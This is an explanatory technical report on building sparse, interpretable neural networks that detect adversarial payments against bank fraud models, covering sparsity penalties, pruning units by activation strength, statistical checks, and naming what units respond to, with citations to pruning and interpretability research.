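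For units with two inputs, the grouping rule excludes few combinations. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs. If the inputs fall into 20 groups of five, the rule excludes the 200 pairs within groups and leaves 4,750. The rule mainly helps by preventing units from counting the same information twice. The bank still has thousands of units, and the few available tags are used to choose among them.

The rule also excludes some useful comparisons. A payment of $900 is more unusual on a card that averages $30 than on one that averages $800, but the payment amount and the average amount probably belong to the same group, so no unit could compare them. Zoldi and colleagues include the ratio of the two among their inputs, and the bank can add a similar input for any other comparison it thinks of in advance.

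The model is "self-calibrating" because, in the 2012 version, each unit compares its inputs with limits that change with the traffic. A typical limit is the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of payments exceed. After each batch of payments, the software raises its estimate of this value if more than 5% exceeded it and lowers it if fewer did. A daily number of payments that was unusual in November may therefore be normal in December. The software can keep separate limits for cash withdrawals, foreign payments and other segments. Values below the limit count as zero, and a cap prevents one very large value from dominating the total.

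In the adversarial version, the bank rescales inputs with a fixed average and standard deviation, as for the L1 penalty, and initially gives all the inputs to a unit equal weight. Equal weights suit patterns where both values are high, such as a large amount after a long gap, but if a large amount comes with an unusually low number of recent payments, the low value would cancel out the high one. The bank could add a reversed copy of each input to the same group, or train the input weights after fixing the connections, which Zoldi and Rahman also allow.

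Zoldi and colleagues recommend 40 to 50 hidden units and at least 100 inputs for fraud detection. They report that such a model beat conventional neural networks on data from after the training period, because its limits kept up with changing behaviour, but they give no figures. The comparison was about detecting fraud in general, so it gives little evidence of how well factor groups represent weaknesses in a particular decision model.

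### Group penalties, L0 penalties and fixed limits

The L1 penalty reduces the total size of the weights, but the bank wants each hidden unit to have few inputs. A network with very few connections overall could still have one unit with ten inputs.

Group lasso applies the penalty to sets of weights, so the weights in a set shrink and reach zero together. The penalty removes whole inputs from the network if each set contains all the weights leaving one input, and whole units if each set contains all the weights entering one unit. Both groupings are useful for making a large network smaller, but neither limits the number of inputs to each remaining unit.

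An L0 penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every non-zero weight, so it doesn't shrink important weights as L1 does. The L1 penalty is 20 times as large for a weight of 2 as for a weight of 0.1. Retraining the surviving weights without the penalty can correct this shrinkage. L0 is harder to train with because the number of non-zero weights changes in jumps, which leaves no useful gradient. A common solution gives each connection a random on-off gate and penalizes the probability that the gate is open. This penalty still applies to the network as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on the inputs to each unit.

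A fixed limit does. Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-Sparse*, give each unit a separate score for every input and connect it only to the k inputs with the highest scores. Choosing the top k is also a jump, so during training they calculate the corrections as if each input had a probability of selection:

πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c)

Here sᵢ is the input's score, σ is the S-shaped curve, τ controls how sharp the choice is, and the software sets c so that the probabilities add up to k. With four inputs scoring 2, 1, 0 and −1, k = 2 and τ = 1, the probabilities are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. The unit uses only the first two inputs, but the third still receives corrections and can displace the second if that would reduce the errors.

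Soegeng and colleagues compared this with three other ways to limit inputs in the same type of network. The number in brackets after each figure below is the number of conditions in the rules they extracted. In the first three columns, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of variation that the model explains.

| Way of limiting inputs | Heart disease | Diabetes | Yeast proteins | Abalone age |
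|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit with separate scores | 0.931 (11) | 0.829 (7) | 0.826 (110) | 0.512 (61) |
| L0 gates | 0.893 (55) | 0.757 (11) | 0.811 (123) | about 0 (1) |
| L1, then removing small weights | 0.902 (155) | 0.676 (17) | 0.798 (96) | 0.152 (3) |
| L1, then keeping the k largest weights | 0.904 (321) | 0.716 (20) | 0.812 (133) | 0.152 (4) |

The fixed limit gave the best predictions on all four datasets. Soegeng and colleagues say this is because a network trained without a limit spreads information across all its connections, so removing most of them afterwards destroys what it has learned. FICO's procedure may have the same problem, since it also starts from a dense network. But FICO would split a complex unit instead of just cutting its connections, and the comparison didn't include splitting. It also covered only four datasets, and all three researchers are affiliated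 with a company that sells TT-Sparse.

The same study gives some support for keeping N small. Its units have yes-or-no outputs, so the researchers could convert each unit into an exact logical rule and count the conditions. Across 28 datasets, the rules averaged 1.7 conditions for units with two inputs and 19.2 for units with six. The researchers reduced these averages to 1.5 and 7.1 by ignoring input combinations that never occurred in the training data. This shortcut is unsuitable for a bank's adversary detector, because the simplified rule may give a different output from the network on exactly the combinations that attackers look for.

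FICO can also forbid particular combinations of inputs. In its work on bias, analysts who find an objectionable unit can retrain the network so that no hidden unit connects to the same two inputs. A fraud team could likewise forbid a pair that reflects a quirk in the synthetic payments.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Zoldi and Rahman leave λ to be set by trial and error. A bank would train the detector at a range of values, from a penalty so light that most units keep all their inputs to one so heavy that no unit keeps any. At each value, it would record how well the detector predicts tags on payments held back from training and how many units meet the threshold. It could then choose the heaviest penalty that keeps performance within an acceptable margin of the best.

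*Building Envelope Inversion by Data-driven Interpretation of Ground Penetrating Radar* (2026) reports such a series for a network with eight hidden units that finds the studs inside walls. Under the heaviest penalty, the network used a single input and was right about 93.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that used all the inputs. With lighter penalties, the network used more inputs and became more accurate, and with 11 inputs it beat every random forest in the study. These counts cover the whole network, so a bank would also have to check how many inputs each unit uses.

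To choose the penalty, the bank should measure how many of the tagged payments appear among the adversary detector's highest scores. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a penalty that removes every connection leaves a detector that always predicts 0 and is nearly always right. Even with the better measure, the bank would be choosing the penalty whose detector best predicts the tags, including the wrong ones. If the bank has confirmed attacks from past investigations, it would do better to save them for choosing the penalty than to add them to the training data.

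### What sparsity costs in accuracy

FICO's published figures mostly concern the benefits of neural networks and of the features they find. The 15% gain over a scorecard in the home-equity example is for the network before FICO makes it sparse. For the FICO Score itself, Zoldi and Rahman report a gain of less than 2% from neural networks, although building the model took 40 hours instead of 800. Even a small loss from sparsity could cancel out a gain of that size.

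A more relevant example is a FICO model that predicts which customers will stop using a credit card. According to Electronic Payments International, FICO's data scientists found an interaction between how often and how recently customers had used their cards, and adding it to a scorecard improved predictions by about 10%. A single two-input feature can evidently help a lot, but this compares scorecards with and without the feature, so it doesn't show how much performance a dense network loses when FICO limits its hidden units to two inputs. On the census data, FICO says the performance of the dense and sparse networks was "very similar" but doesn't give a number.

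Soegeng and colleagues compare TT-Sparse more broadly with TabM, a leading neural network for tabular data that does not limit the inputs to each hidden unit. TT-Sparse did better on five of the 14 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. Two of the five were about credit. TT-Sparse scored 0.792 on credit card defaults, compared with 0.788 for TabM, and 0.792 on a set of 1,000 loan applicants, compared with 0.733. It did much worse than TabM on some other datasets, scoring 0.882 on electricity prices and 0.855 on forest cover, compared with 0.967 and 0.980. TabM also did better on all seven datasets where the task was to predict a quantity.

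Dataset size may explain part of this difference. With 1,000 loan applicants, a flexible network can easily learn chance patterns in the sample, so a limit on inputs may help. The forest data contain 581,012 cases, enough for a flexible network to learn complicated patterns that small units miss. A bank has many millions of payments, which suggests that such limits would make its decision model worse. But the number of tagged payments available to the detector may be closer to the size of the loan dataset, which is one reason to keep the two models separate.

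Limits on inputs can also protect a model from irrelevant data. In *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees* (2025), each unit selects a single input and learns a curve for it, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the curves. When the researchers added more and more inputs of pure noise, this network's performance stayed fairly stable while a standard network's fell quickly. But a sum of separate curves can't represent an interaction, such as a long gap that matters only when the amount is large. A limit of one input would therefore be too strict for many adversarial latent features.

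Leaving the connections alone and describing the units afterwards can preserve nearly all the accuracy. In *XNNTab*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained an ordinary network and then a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's activations using only a few active units at a time. They described each new unit with a rule for the cases that activated it most. On seven datasets, the resulting model scored at most 0.001 below the ordinary network on a measure that gives each class equal weight, and on five it scored slightly higher. It fell behind XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on six of the seven, scoring 0.878 to XGBoost's 0.942 on the forest data.

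The rules averaged 2.4 conditions, close to FICO's threshold, but they describe their units only partially. One rule from the census data covers women aged 18 or under who work fewer than 25 hours a week, and it accounts for 24% of the cases that strongly activate its unit. The unit still depends on every input, so any of them could be involved in the other 76%. If each unit had at most two inputs, an analyst could see everything that affects it. That may be worth some loss of accuracy in a detector meant to reveal unknown weaknesses, and a bank can measure the loss by comparing the detector with a dense one trained on the same tags.

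## Pruning units by average activation

Factor groups allow thousands of hidden units, so to choose among them, the bank runs its labelled payments through the semi-supervised model and records how strongly each unit activates.

### The two strength formulas

Zoldi and Rahman call the result a unit's strength and give two formulas for it. The simpler one is the unit's average activation over all N payments:

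strength = Σ h(T) / N

Here h(T) is the unit's activation on payment T. The contrast form averages the tagged and untagged payments separately and compares the two:

strength = (average of h over payments tagged 1) / (average of h over payments tagged 0) − 1

A unit that responds equally to both has a strength of 0. One that responds twice as strongly to tagged payments has a strength of 1, and one that never fires on them has a strength of −1. The bank keeps every unit with a positive strength and zeroes the rest. It also uses the strengths to adjust the weights between the remaining units and the output.

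The rule of keeping only positive units is useful mainly with the contrast form. If activations are never negative, the plain average is positive for every unit that ever fires, so the rule removes only dead units. With an S-shaped activation function whose output is always above zero, it removes nothing. Averaging over the tagged payments alone has the same flaw. One of the application's claims nevertheless combines the rule with the plain average, while the description applies it to the contrast form.

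Suppose a bank has 200 tagged and 9,800 untagged payments, and four units with these averages:

| Unit | Average on tagged | Average on untagged | Plain average over all | Contrast strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.208 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.394 | −0.75 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 9 |

The contrast form keeps units A and D. The plain average would keep all four units and rank C highest, because 98% of the payments are untagged and C is the most active unit on untagged payments.

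C carries some information, since a payment that leaves it inactive is more likely to be tagged. A detector could use this by giving C a negative output weight. Dropping C makes sense if the bank mainly wants a list of attack patterns, because C describes ordinary behaviour, but it may make the detector somewhat less accurate.

### Activations below zero

The ratio stops making sense when activations can be negative. For example, a tanh unit might average −0.2 on tagged payments and −0.4 on untagged ones. Its activation is higher on the tagged payments, but its strength is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the bank drops it. If the averages were swapped, the strength would be 1 and the bank would keep a unit whose activation is lower on suspicious payments. A unit that averages 0.3 on tagged payments and −0.1 on untagged ones separates them well but gets a strength of −4.

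Strength can't distinguish between linear units that have no bias. Such a unit only adds up its weighted inputs, and because the rescaled inputs average zero, its output does too. Its total over the tagged payments is therefore minus its total over the untagged ones. Dividing its tagged average by its untagged average gives −N₀/N₁, where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of untagged and tagged payments. With 9,800 untagged and 200 tagged payments, every such unit has a strength of −49 − 1 = −50, whatever it detects, and the bank would discard them all.

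A bank can prevent this by using an activation function that never goes below zero. FICO's 2012 model did something similar by counting any input below its limit as zero. An S-shaped function also avoids negative values, but it outputs 0.5 when its total input is zero, and this background level dilutes the ratio. Adding 0.5 to both of A's averages would reduce A's strength from 2 to 0.57 without changing how well A separates the payments.

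Alternatively, the bank could subtract the untagged average from the tagged one and divide by the unit's standard deviation. This measure works for both positive and negative activations, and a constant background doesn't affect it. It is also less likely to give a high score to a unit that rarely fires. D scores about 0.26 if it outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, while A would score 1.3 if its standard deviation were 0.3.

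### Units that pass by luck

D has by far the highest contrast strength in the table, but there is little evidence for it. An average of 0.01 over the 200 tagged payments means that D fired on two of them. It also fired on about ten untagged payments. If it had fired on only one tagged payment, its strength would be 4, and if it had fired on none, its strength would be −1.

Such units can easily arise by chance. Suppose a unit fires on 12 of the 10,000 payments, regardless of their tags. Each firing has a 2% chance of falling on a tagged payment, so there is a 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, chance that at least one does. One firing on a tagged payment gives the unit a strength of about 3.5, well above A's. If a bank started with 1,000 such units, about 23 would fire on two or more tagged payments and look roughly as good as D. A unit that fired only once in the whole dataset, on a tagged payment,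 would have infinite strength because its untagged average is zero.

Useless units that fire often are a different problem. Zoldi and Rahman point out that a unit that fires at random has a strength of 0, but this is true only on average. In a given sample, about half of these units will have a strength slightly above 0 and be kept. If 50 of the 4,750 two-input units in the earlier example of 100 inputs detect real weaknesses, about 2,350 useless ones will also remain, making up 98% of the units kept.

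A higher cut-off would help with these frequent units, and the application's claims allow for one, since they refer to "a certain level of strength". For a useless unit whose average activation and standard deviation are both 0.3, the strength typically differs from zero by about 0.07 when there are 200 tagged payments. A cut-off of 0.25 would remove nearly all such units. With ten tagged payments, the typical error is about 0.3, and the same cut-off would keep roughly a fifth of them. Tags are scarce here, so the second case is more likely. A higher cut-off does little about rare units such as D, whose strengths are far above any reasonable cut-off.

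Pruning also leaves duplicate units in place. If one factor group holds five measures of payment size and another holds five measures of time since the last purchase, 25 units can combine size with time. If one has a high strength, most of the others probably will too. The grouping rule doesn't prevent this because it applies to each unit separately. If all 25 feed the output, the size-and-time pattern could outweigh every other pattern in the detector's score.

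Finally, a bank that tests the detector on the tags it used to choose the units will overestimate how well it works. Suppose the bank starts with 1,000 independent, equally variable units, all useless. It keeps the 500 or so with positive strengths and adds up their activations. On the same 200 tagged payments, this total would score about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Each kept unit happened to be slightly more active on those payments, and these slight differences add up across 500 units. On new payments, the score would fall to 0.5.

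### Making the selection more reliable

Zoldi and Rahman don't specify any check on this kind of luck, but standard statistical methods can deal with most of it.

The simplest rule is a minimum firing count. Requiring a unit to fire on at least 20 of the 200 tagged payments would remove D, but it would also remove a unit that detected a real attack with only two examples, and a new attack may well have that few. Instead of deleting rare units with high strengths, the bank could set them aside, generate synthetic payments that fit each one's pattern, and score these with the decision model. If the scores are improbably low, the pattern exposes a weakness in the model. If they are ordinary, the two firings were probably chance.

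A bootstrap interval shows how much a strength depends on the particular payments in the sample. The bank draws 200 payments at random from the tagged ones, allowing repeats, and does the same with the 9,800 untagged ones. It then recalculates the strength. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If A's activations have standard deviations of 0.4 on tagged payments and 0.3 on untagged ones, its interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.3. D's interval runs from −1 to above 30, because about 13% of the draws contain neither of its tagged firings.

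The bank would then keep a unit only if the whole interval is above zero. About 2.5% of the frequent but useless units would survive instead of about 50%, or roughly 120 instead of 2,350 in the example above. The bank should draw whole cards at random, with all their payments, because payments on the same card are not independent, and thirty tagged payments by one thief are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty.

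To get a fair estimate of performance, the bank chooses units on one part of the tagged payments and tests the detector on the rest. With only ten tagged payments, it could rotate the parts so that each payment is tested once, repeating the whole selection each time. This held-out test doesn't correct errors in the tags. If thin bins in the probability tables produce false tags, the same kind of false tag will appear in both parts, and a unit that detects thin bins will pass the test.

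After pruning, the bank should also refit the output weights on only the payments it used to choose the units. A light L1 penalty during refitting would tend to keep one or two of the 25 amount-and-gap units and remove the others. If the bank has very few tagged payments, it is safer to group units with similar activations first and keep one from each group, because ten tagged payments can't support separate weights for hundreds of units.

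### Activity as a guide to importance

Pruning research mostly aims to make large networks smaller and faster. It uses no tags and evaluates methods by how much accuracy the network keeps, so it can't test whether the contrast form finds attack patterns. But it shows when a unit's average activation is a good guide to what the unit contributes.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, measured each unit's average percentage of zeros, which is the share of its outputs that are exactly zero. In VGG-16, an image classifier, 631 units had a percentage above 90% across 50,000 photographs. From the two layers that held most of the network's weights, the researchers removed units whose percentage was unusually high for their layer, then retrained the network and repeated the process. After six rounds, the network was 2.59 times smaller, and the correct label was among its top five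 guesses 89.79% of the time, up from 88.44%. Some of this gain may come from the extra training.

Pruning by average activation would remove D first, since it is inactive on about 99.9% of payments. A network that classifies photographs can do without such a unit, but a bank looking for rare attacks might want to keep it. *Bonsai* (2026) includes a unit's maximum activation and its range among its pruning criteria, and either would keep a unit that fires rarely but strongly.

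A direct way to measure a unit's importance is ablation, which means switching the unit off and seeing how much the network's errors change. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, did this for all 4,224 units of a VGG-16 network that they had retrained to recognize 200 species of birds. They then checked how closely cheaper measures reproduced the ranking. One was their own estimate, based on a Taylor expansion:

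importance = |h × ∂C/∂h|

This criterion multiplies a unit's activation, h, by the rate at which the training loss, C, changes with it, which approximates how much the loss would change if the activation fell to zero. The table gives rank correlations with ablation within layers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. AlexNet is an older image classifier, trained and tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

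| Measure | VGG-16, birds | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Percentage of zeros | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Taylor estimate | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Mean activation was a fair guide to a unit's importance in the bird network but almost useless in AlexNet, probably because the bird network had more spare capacity. The bird network was a VGG-16 that had learned to recognize a thousand kinds of object and now needed only the units relevant to birds, so many of the others were idle. AlexNet was still used for the task it was trained on, so it probably had fewer idle units. FICO's semi-supervised model resembles the bird network because it starts with far more units than it needs.

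The Taylor estimate does better because it accounts for how the rest of the network uses the unit. In a detector with one hidden layer and a standard loss function, the estimate for a payment is the size of the prediction error times the unit's output weight times its activation. The strength formulas leave out the output weight, so a unit with a strength of 2 may still have almost no effect on the detector's score. If the detector has only a few thousand units, the bank can measure their effects directly by ablating each one in turn.

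Molchanov and colleagues also warn against removing units just because the network seems to perform better without them. Pruning the units whose removal changed the errors least, in either direction, preserved more accuracy than pruning those whose removal reduced errors most. The improvements from removing units individually couldn't simply be summed, because each removal changed what the remaining units contributed.

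Recent work has mostly moved towards combining a unit's activity with some measure of its effect. *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) tested this in networks whose units send brief pulses, comparing a count of each unit's pulses with a measure that also includes the size of its weights. The two did equally well under light pruning. At 50% sparsity, accuracy was 64.7% with the combined measure and 1.4% with the pulse count alone. By that stage the silent units had already been removed, so the choice was among units that all fired.

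*DADP* (2026) scores each connection by multiplying the activation of the unit that feeds it by the sensitivity of the network's errors to the unit that receives it. It averages the product over 100 to 500 training steps to smooth out noise. It can therefore prune a connection either because the source unit is inactive or because the target unit has little effect on errors. A bank could use a similar rule after refitting the output weights, dropping any unit that scores well on contrast but barely affects the output.

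### Removing a unit without shifting the score

A unit that is always on contributes only a constant to the score. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) builds on this idea. It removes the units whose activations vary least and replaces each one with its average activation, which it adds to the bias of the next layer. The expected squared error from replacing an activation with its average is the activation's variance, so removing the least variable units causes the least error at that point in the network.

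They tested this on DeiT-Base, an image classifier with 81.73% accuracy, by removing half the hidden units in the layers they pruned. Accuracy fell to 66.40% before any retraining. When they selected units by variance but didn't add the averages to the bias, it fell to 26.04%. Retraining for ten passes through the training data raised the two versions to 80.99% and 80.62%, respectively.

FICO's procedure zeroes the units it discards, as in the version that did badly before retraining. If B had an output weight of 2, removing it would lower the output total by 0.6 on an average payment. The ranking of payments might hardly change, but any threshold the bank had set for a suspicious score would be wrong. The bank can add the 0.6 to the output bias, or refit the bias and the output weights together.

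Berisha and colleagues also found that activity has to be measured after the activation function. Selecting units by the variance of their total inputs left an accuracy of 0.43%, compared with 66.40% when selecting by the variance of their outputs. A total input can vary widely below zero while the output hardly changes. A bank that computed strengths from the weighted sums of its rescaled inputs would have the same problem, and would also produce negative averages.

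A unit's variance measures its importance only in some networks. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that ranking units by variance gives the same order as ranking them by the effect of intervening on them, provided the errors are equally sensitive to every unit in the layer. That condition won't hold in a detector whose output weights differ widely. There, a unit with low variance can matter more than one with high variance if its output weight is much larger.

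Pruning in stages is safer than removing every rejected unit at once. Hu and colleagues saw top-five accuracy fall from 88.44% to 85.90% after a first round of pruning in two layers, but to 46.65% when they pruned four sets of layers together. Retraining then raised the lower figure to 89.58%, but a bank with few tagged payments has much less data to retrain with. *Bonsai* can recalculate its criteria after pruning each layer, because removing some units changes how much the others contribute. In a detector with one hidden layer, pruning other units doesn't change a unit's contrast strength, but it changes how useful that unit is. If 24 of the 25 amount-and-gap units are pruned, the last one becomes much more important.

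### Whether attacks activate their own units

The contrast form assumes that attacks activate some units more than ordinary payments do. The best-known test of a similar idea concerns backdoors, which someone plants in a network during training so that it behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*Fine-Pruning*, 2018) ran ordinary data through three networks with backdoors and removed units from one late layer, from lowest to highest average activation. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary data had dropped by 4%.

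Pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recognition network, from 77% to 13% in a speech network and from 98% to 35% in a traffic sign network. Retraining the pruned speech and traffic sign networks on ordinary data lowered their rates further, to 2% and 29%. The speech network lost almost no accuracy, and the traffic sign network became slightly more accurate.

Pruning first removed units that never fired, which affected neither accuracy nor the backdoor. It then removed units that fired for the trigger but not for ordinary data, which disabled the backdoor. Average activation on ordinary data was close to zero for both groups, so it couldn't tell them apart. The contrast form can, and it would give the trigger units very high strengths. This somewhat supports FICO's approach, although a planted backdoor is a special case. A thief who exploits the way a model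 generalizes hasn't planted anything in it. Liu and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can use the same units as normal behaviour.

Attacks on unmodified networks are closer to the thief's situation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng et al., 2021) compared ordinary photographs with copies that an attack algorithm had altered slightly to fool the network. In the 512-unit layer before the output, the altered images often activated units that ordinary images rarely used, which is the kind of difference the contrast form detects. The altered images also produced higher activations in general.

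That general rise is a problem for a cut-off at zero. If tagged payments make every unit 10% more active, every useless unit gets a strength of about 0.1, and collecting more data won't change that. Such a rise is plausible because many tagged payments will be unusually large, and every unit with an input related to size will respond. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. It normalizes activations within each token (a word or part of a word) before adding them up, so tokens with high activations overall don't dominate. A bank could likewise divide each activation by the average across all units for that payment before calculating strengths. The strengths would then show which units respond more than the others.

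Bai and colleagues also tested whether suppressing unhelpful units makes a network harder to fool. They trained a network to weight each unit by how much it helped to identify the class, and compared it with a network trained on altered images in the usual way. Accuracy against a 20-step attack rose from 46.50% to 48.88%. A network with the same extra component but no suppression reached 44.20%, so the gain came from the suppression.

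Some of the larger gains are less convincing. In one version, the network was right 67.17% of the time against a multi-step attack and 65.21% against a weaker, one-step attack. The multi-step attack should have done more damage, so it probably failed for technical reasons. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) retested the method on a larger network with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that researchers consider more reliable. Accuracy was 51.67% against a 20-step attack and 46.62% against AutoAttack.

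A unit that becomes more active during an attack may be part of the network's defence, so higher activation isn't necessarily harmful. *CIFS* (2021) found that, when a network is attacked, training on altered images boosts the units that support the correct answer and suppresses those that support wrong answers. In an adversary detection model, the sign of the refitted output weight would show whether a unit raises or lowers the suspicion score.

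*MeanSparse* (2024) keeps every unit but blocks small variations around its average activation, so only large deviations reach the next layer. Adding this to networks already trained on altered images raised the best published accuracy under attack on three standard image datasets, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. A bank could adapt the idea by counting a unit as active only when its activation is well above its usual level. If a unit is moderately active on most payments but very active on a few suspicious ones, this would lower its untagged average much more than its tagged average and make the contrast clearer.

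## Naming what a unit responds to

After pruning, the bank has a list of useful units but no description of what they detect. In their patent, Zoldi and Rahman label their example units LF1, LF2 and LF3. These labels are enough for software that blocks payments activating LF1, but an analyst who wants to fix the decision model needs a plain-English description.

### From weights to a sentence

Suppose a surviving unit has two inputs, the payment amount and the gap since the card's last purchase, and computes

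z = σ(2a + 2g − 3)

Here a and g are the amount and the gap, in standard deviations above their averages. Both weights are positive, so a larger amount or a longer gap raises the activation. The inputs are on the same scale, so equal weights mean that an increase of one standard deviation in either has the same effect. If the weights were 2 and 0.2, the unit would respond mostly to the amount, and the name should put the amount first or leave out the gap.

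The analyst then finds where the unit saturates. Its activation is about 0.05 when a + g is 0, reaches 0.5 when the sum is 1.5, and passes 0.95 when the sum is about 3. Suppose payments average $60 with a standard deviation of $90, and gaps average three days with a standard deviation of four.

| Payment | a | g | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 after 3 days | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $240 after 3 days | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
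| $240 after 11 days | 2 | 2 | 0.99 |
| $420 after 3 days | 4 | 0 | 0.99 |
| $420 after 1 day | 4 | −0.5 | 0.98 |

The obvious name, "large amount and long gap", is only approximately right. The unit responds as strongly to $420 after an ordinary gap as to $240 after a long one, and almost as strongly to $420 the next day. This is because it responds to a weighted sum, in which a large enough value of one input makes up for the other, while a logical AND would require both conditions to hold. FICO (2019) uses the same shorthand in its mortgage example, where one unit's label joins the percentage of accounts never in arrears and a count of revolving balances with "AND".

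A more accurate name would be "amount and gap add up to well above average". The bank could also change the unit to fit its current name, by capping the inputs as FICO's 2012 model does. If each input is capped at 2 and the bias is −6 instead of −3, the activation is 0.88 when both inputs are at the cap and at most 0.12 when one of them is average.

### A written reason for each state

Nalborski avoids the problem by giving each unit several descriptions, one for each combination of its inputs' states. Each input's state is −1, 0 or 1, for a strongly negative, middling or strongly positive contribution. In the credit example, the inputs are the number of debts of at least $500 that have gone to collection and the applicant's credit age (the length of their credit history). The table lists seven of the nine combinations.

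| Collections | Credit age | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | High number of collections and low credit age |
| 1 | 0 | High number of collections |
| 1 | −1 | High number of collections offset by high credit age, or the reverse |
| 0 | 0 | Typical number of collections and typical credit age |
| 0 | −1 | High credit age |
| −1 | 1 | Low number of collections offset by low credit age, or the reverse |
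| −1 | −1 | Low number of collections and high credit age |

The states describe the inputs' contributions, not their values. Credit age has a negative weight in this unit, so a state of 1 means the credit age is low. An analyst who overlooked the sign would write the opposite reason.

When the two inputs have opposite effects, the reason names the stronger one first. Each of the two mixed states therefore needs two versions of its sentence, so the nine states need 11 sentences. As a unit gains inputs, mixed states soon become the majority. They make up 12 of the 27 states with three inputs and 602 of the 729 with six, and most of those would need a sentence about several inputs offsetting several others.

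For the amount-and-gap unit, this scheme labels a $420 payment after three days "large amount" and a $240 payment after 11 days "large amount and long gap", although the activations are the same. Separate reasons are much more useful to an analyst than one name for both. The word "offset" needs care because a long gap offsets a large amount in the decision model but adds to it in the detector. A detector reason such as "large amount offset by short gap" would describe a payment that fits only half of the attack pattern.

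Three states also give only a coarse description. If an input counts as high once its contribution reaches 1, a payment of $104 is "typical" and one of $106 is "large", but so is one of $10,000. Showing the actual values beside the reason would easily fix this.

### Three or four units per decision

A score that depends on 40 units would be hard to explain even with a good reason for every state, so Nalborski trains the network to need only three or four units together for a decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, doesn't require a specific number of reasons for refusing credit, but its official guidance is that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". That guidance concerns applicants, and a fraud analyst could probably cope with more.

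A bank could skip the special training and list the top few units of an ordinary network, but those units might have little to do with the decision. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested this by replacing the last layer of trained networks with a sparse one. One network classified sentences as positive or negative. With its original dense layer, it was right 91.5% of the time using all its units, 53.1% using only the five with the largest weights, and 91.3% using all the others. Guessing would get about 50%, so an explanation based on those five units would have been nearly useless. With the sparse layer, the network was right 90.4% of the time, whether it used all its units or only the top five.

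The top units weren't always enough to preserve accuracy, even in sparse layers. In an image classifier trained to resist attacks, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.8% when the sparse layer could use only ten units for each class. A bank can run the same test on its detector by recomputing each score from the top three units and checking whether the payment stays on the same side of the threshold.

Nalborski's example would do badly on this test, because the contributions of all six units add up to −0.3, while the top three (−3.2, 2.3 and 1.2) add up to 0.3. The training is meant to shrink the remaining contributions, so a finished network may do better. But the top three have mixed signs, so at least one of them pushed the score away from the final decision. A refusal letter that listed all three would present a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. A bank explaining a high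 suspicion score should list only the units that raised it.

### Names that fit only the strongest cases

Analysts often name a unit from the cases that activate it most. For the amount-and-gap unit, this would make the name "large amount and long gap" seem more accurate than it is. Suppose the two inputs are independent and normally distributed, and that "large" and "long" mean more than one standard deviation above average. About 68% of payments with activations above 0.95 fit the name. Only about 10% of those with activations between 0.5 and 0.95 do, and that group is seven times as large.

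The name therefore needs checking against payments that activate the unit strongly, weakly and not at all. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why the inactive cases matter, using a unit that responds only to pets. "Animal" is too broad a name, but it fits every picture that activates the unit, so checking only those pictures wouldn't reveal the error. "Dog" is too narrow, since every dog activates the unit but cats do too. The paper recommends measures that penalize both errors, such as the overlap, the number of cases that fit the name and activate the unit divided by the number that do either.

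Here are three names for the amount-and-gap unit under the same assumptions as before, counting the unit as active above 0.5.

| Name | Active payments that fit the name | Payments fitting the name that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large amount and long gap | 17% | 100% | 0.17 |
| Large amount or long gap | 93% | 46% | 0.45 |
| Amount and gap add up to at least 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

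Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a name fits a unit. They randomly removed correct labels or added wrong ones, either of which should lower a name's score. Only five measures passed, including overlap and ordinary correlation. One that failed compares a unit's average activation on cases that fit the name with its average on the rest. FICO's contrast strength makes a similar comparison between tagged and untagged payments, so a bank shouldn't adapt that formula to check names. The bank should also check each name on different payments from the ones the analyst used to write it.

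Top cases can also suggest a pattern that exists only in one dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied units in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most activated one unit asked about the meaning of songs in questions from the website Quora, described dated events in Wikipedia, and involved people taking out objects in novels. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 patterns per unit. Annotators agreed that the top sentences had a pattern 80% of the time for real units and 82% of the time for random combinations of units. A clear theme in the top cases is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning.

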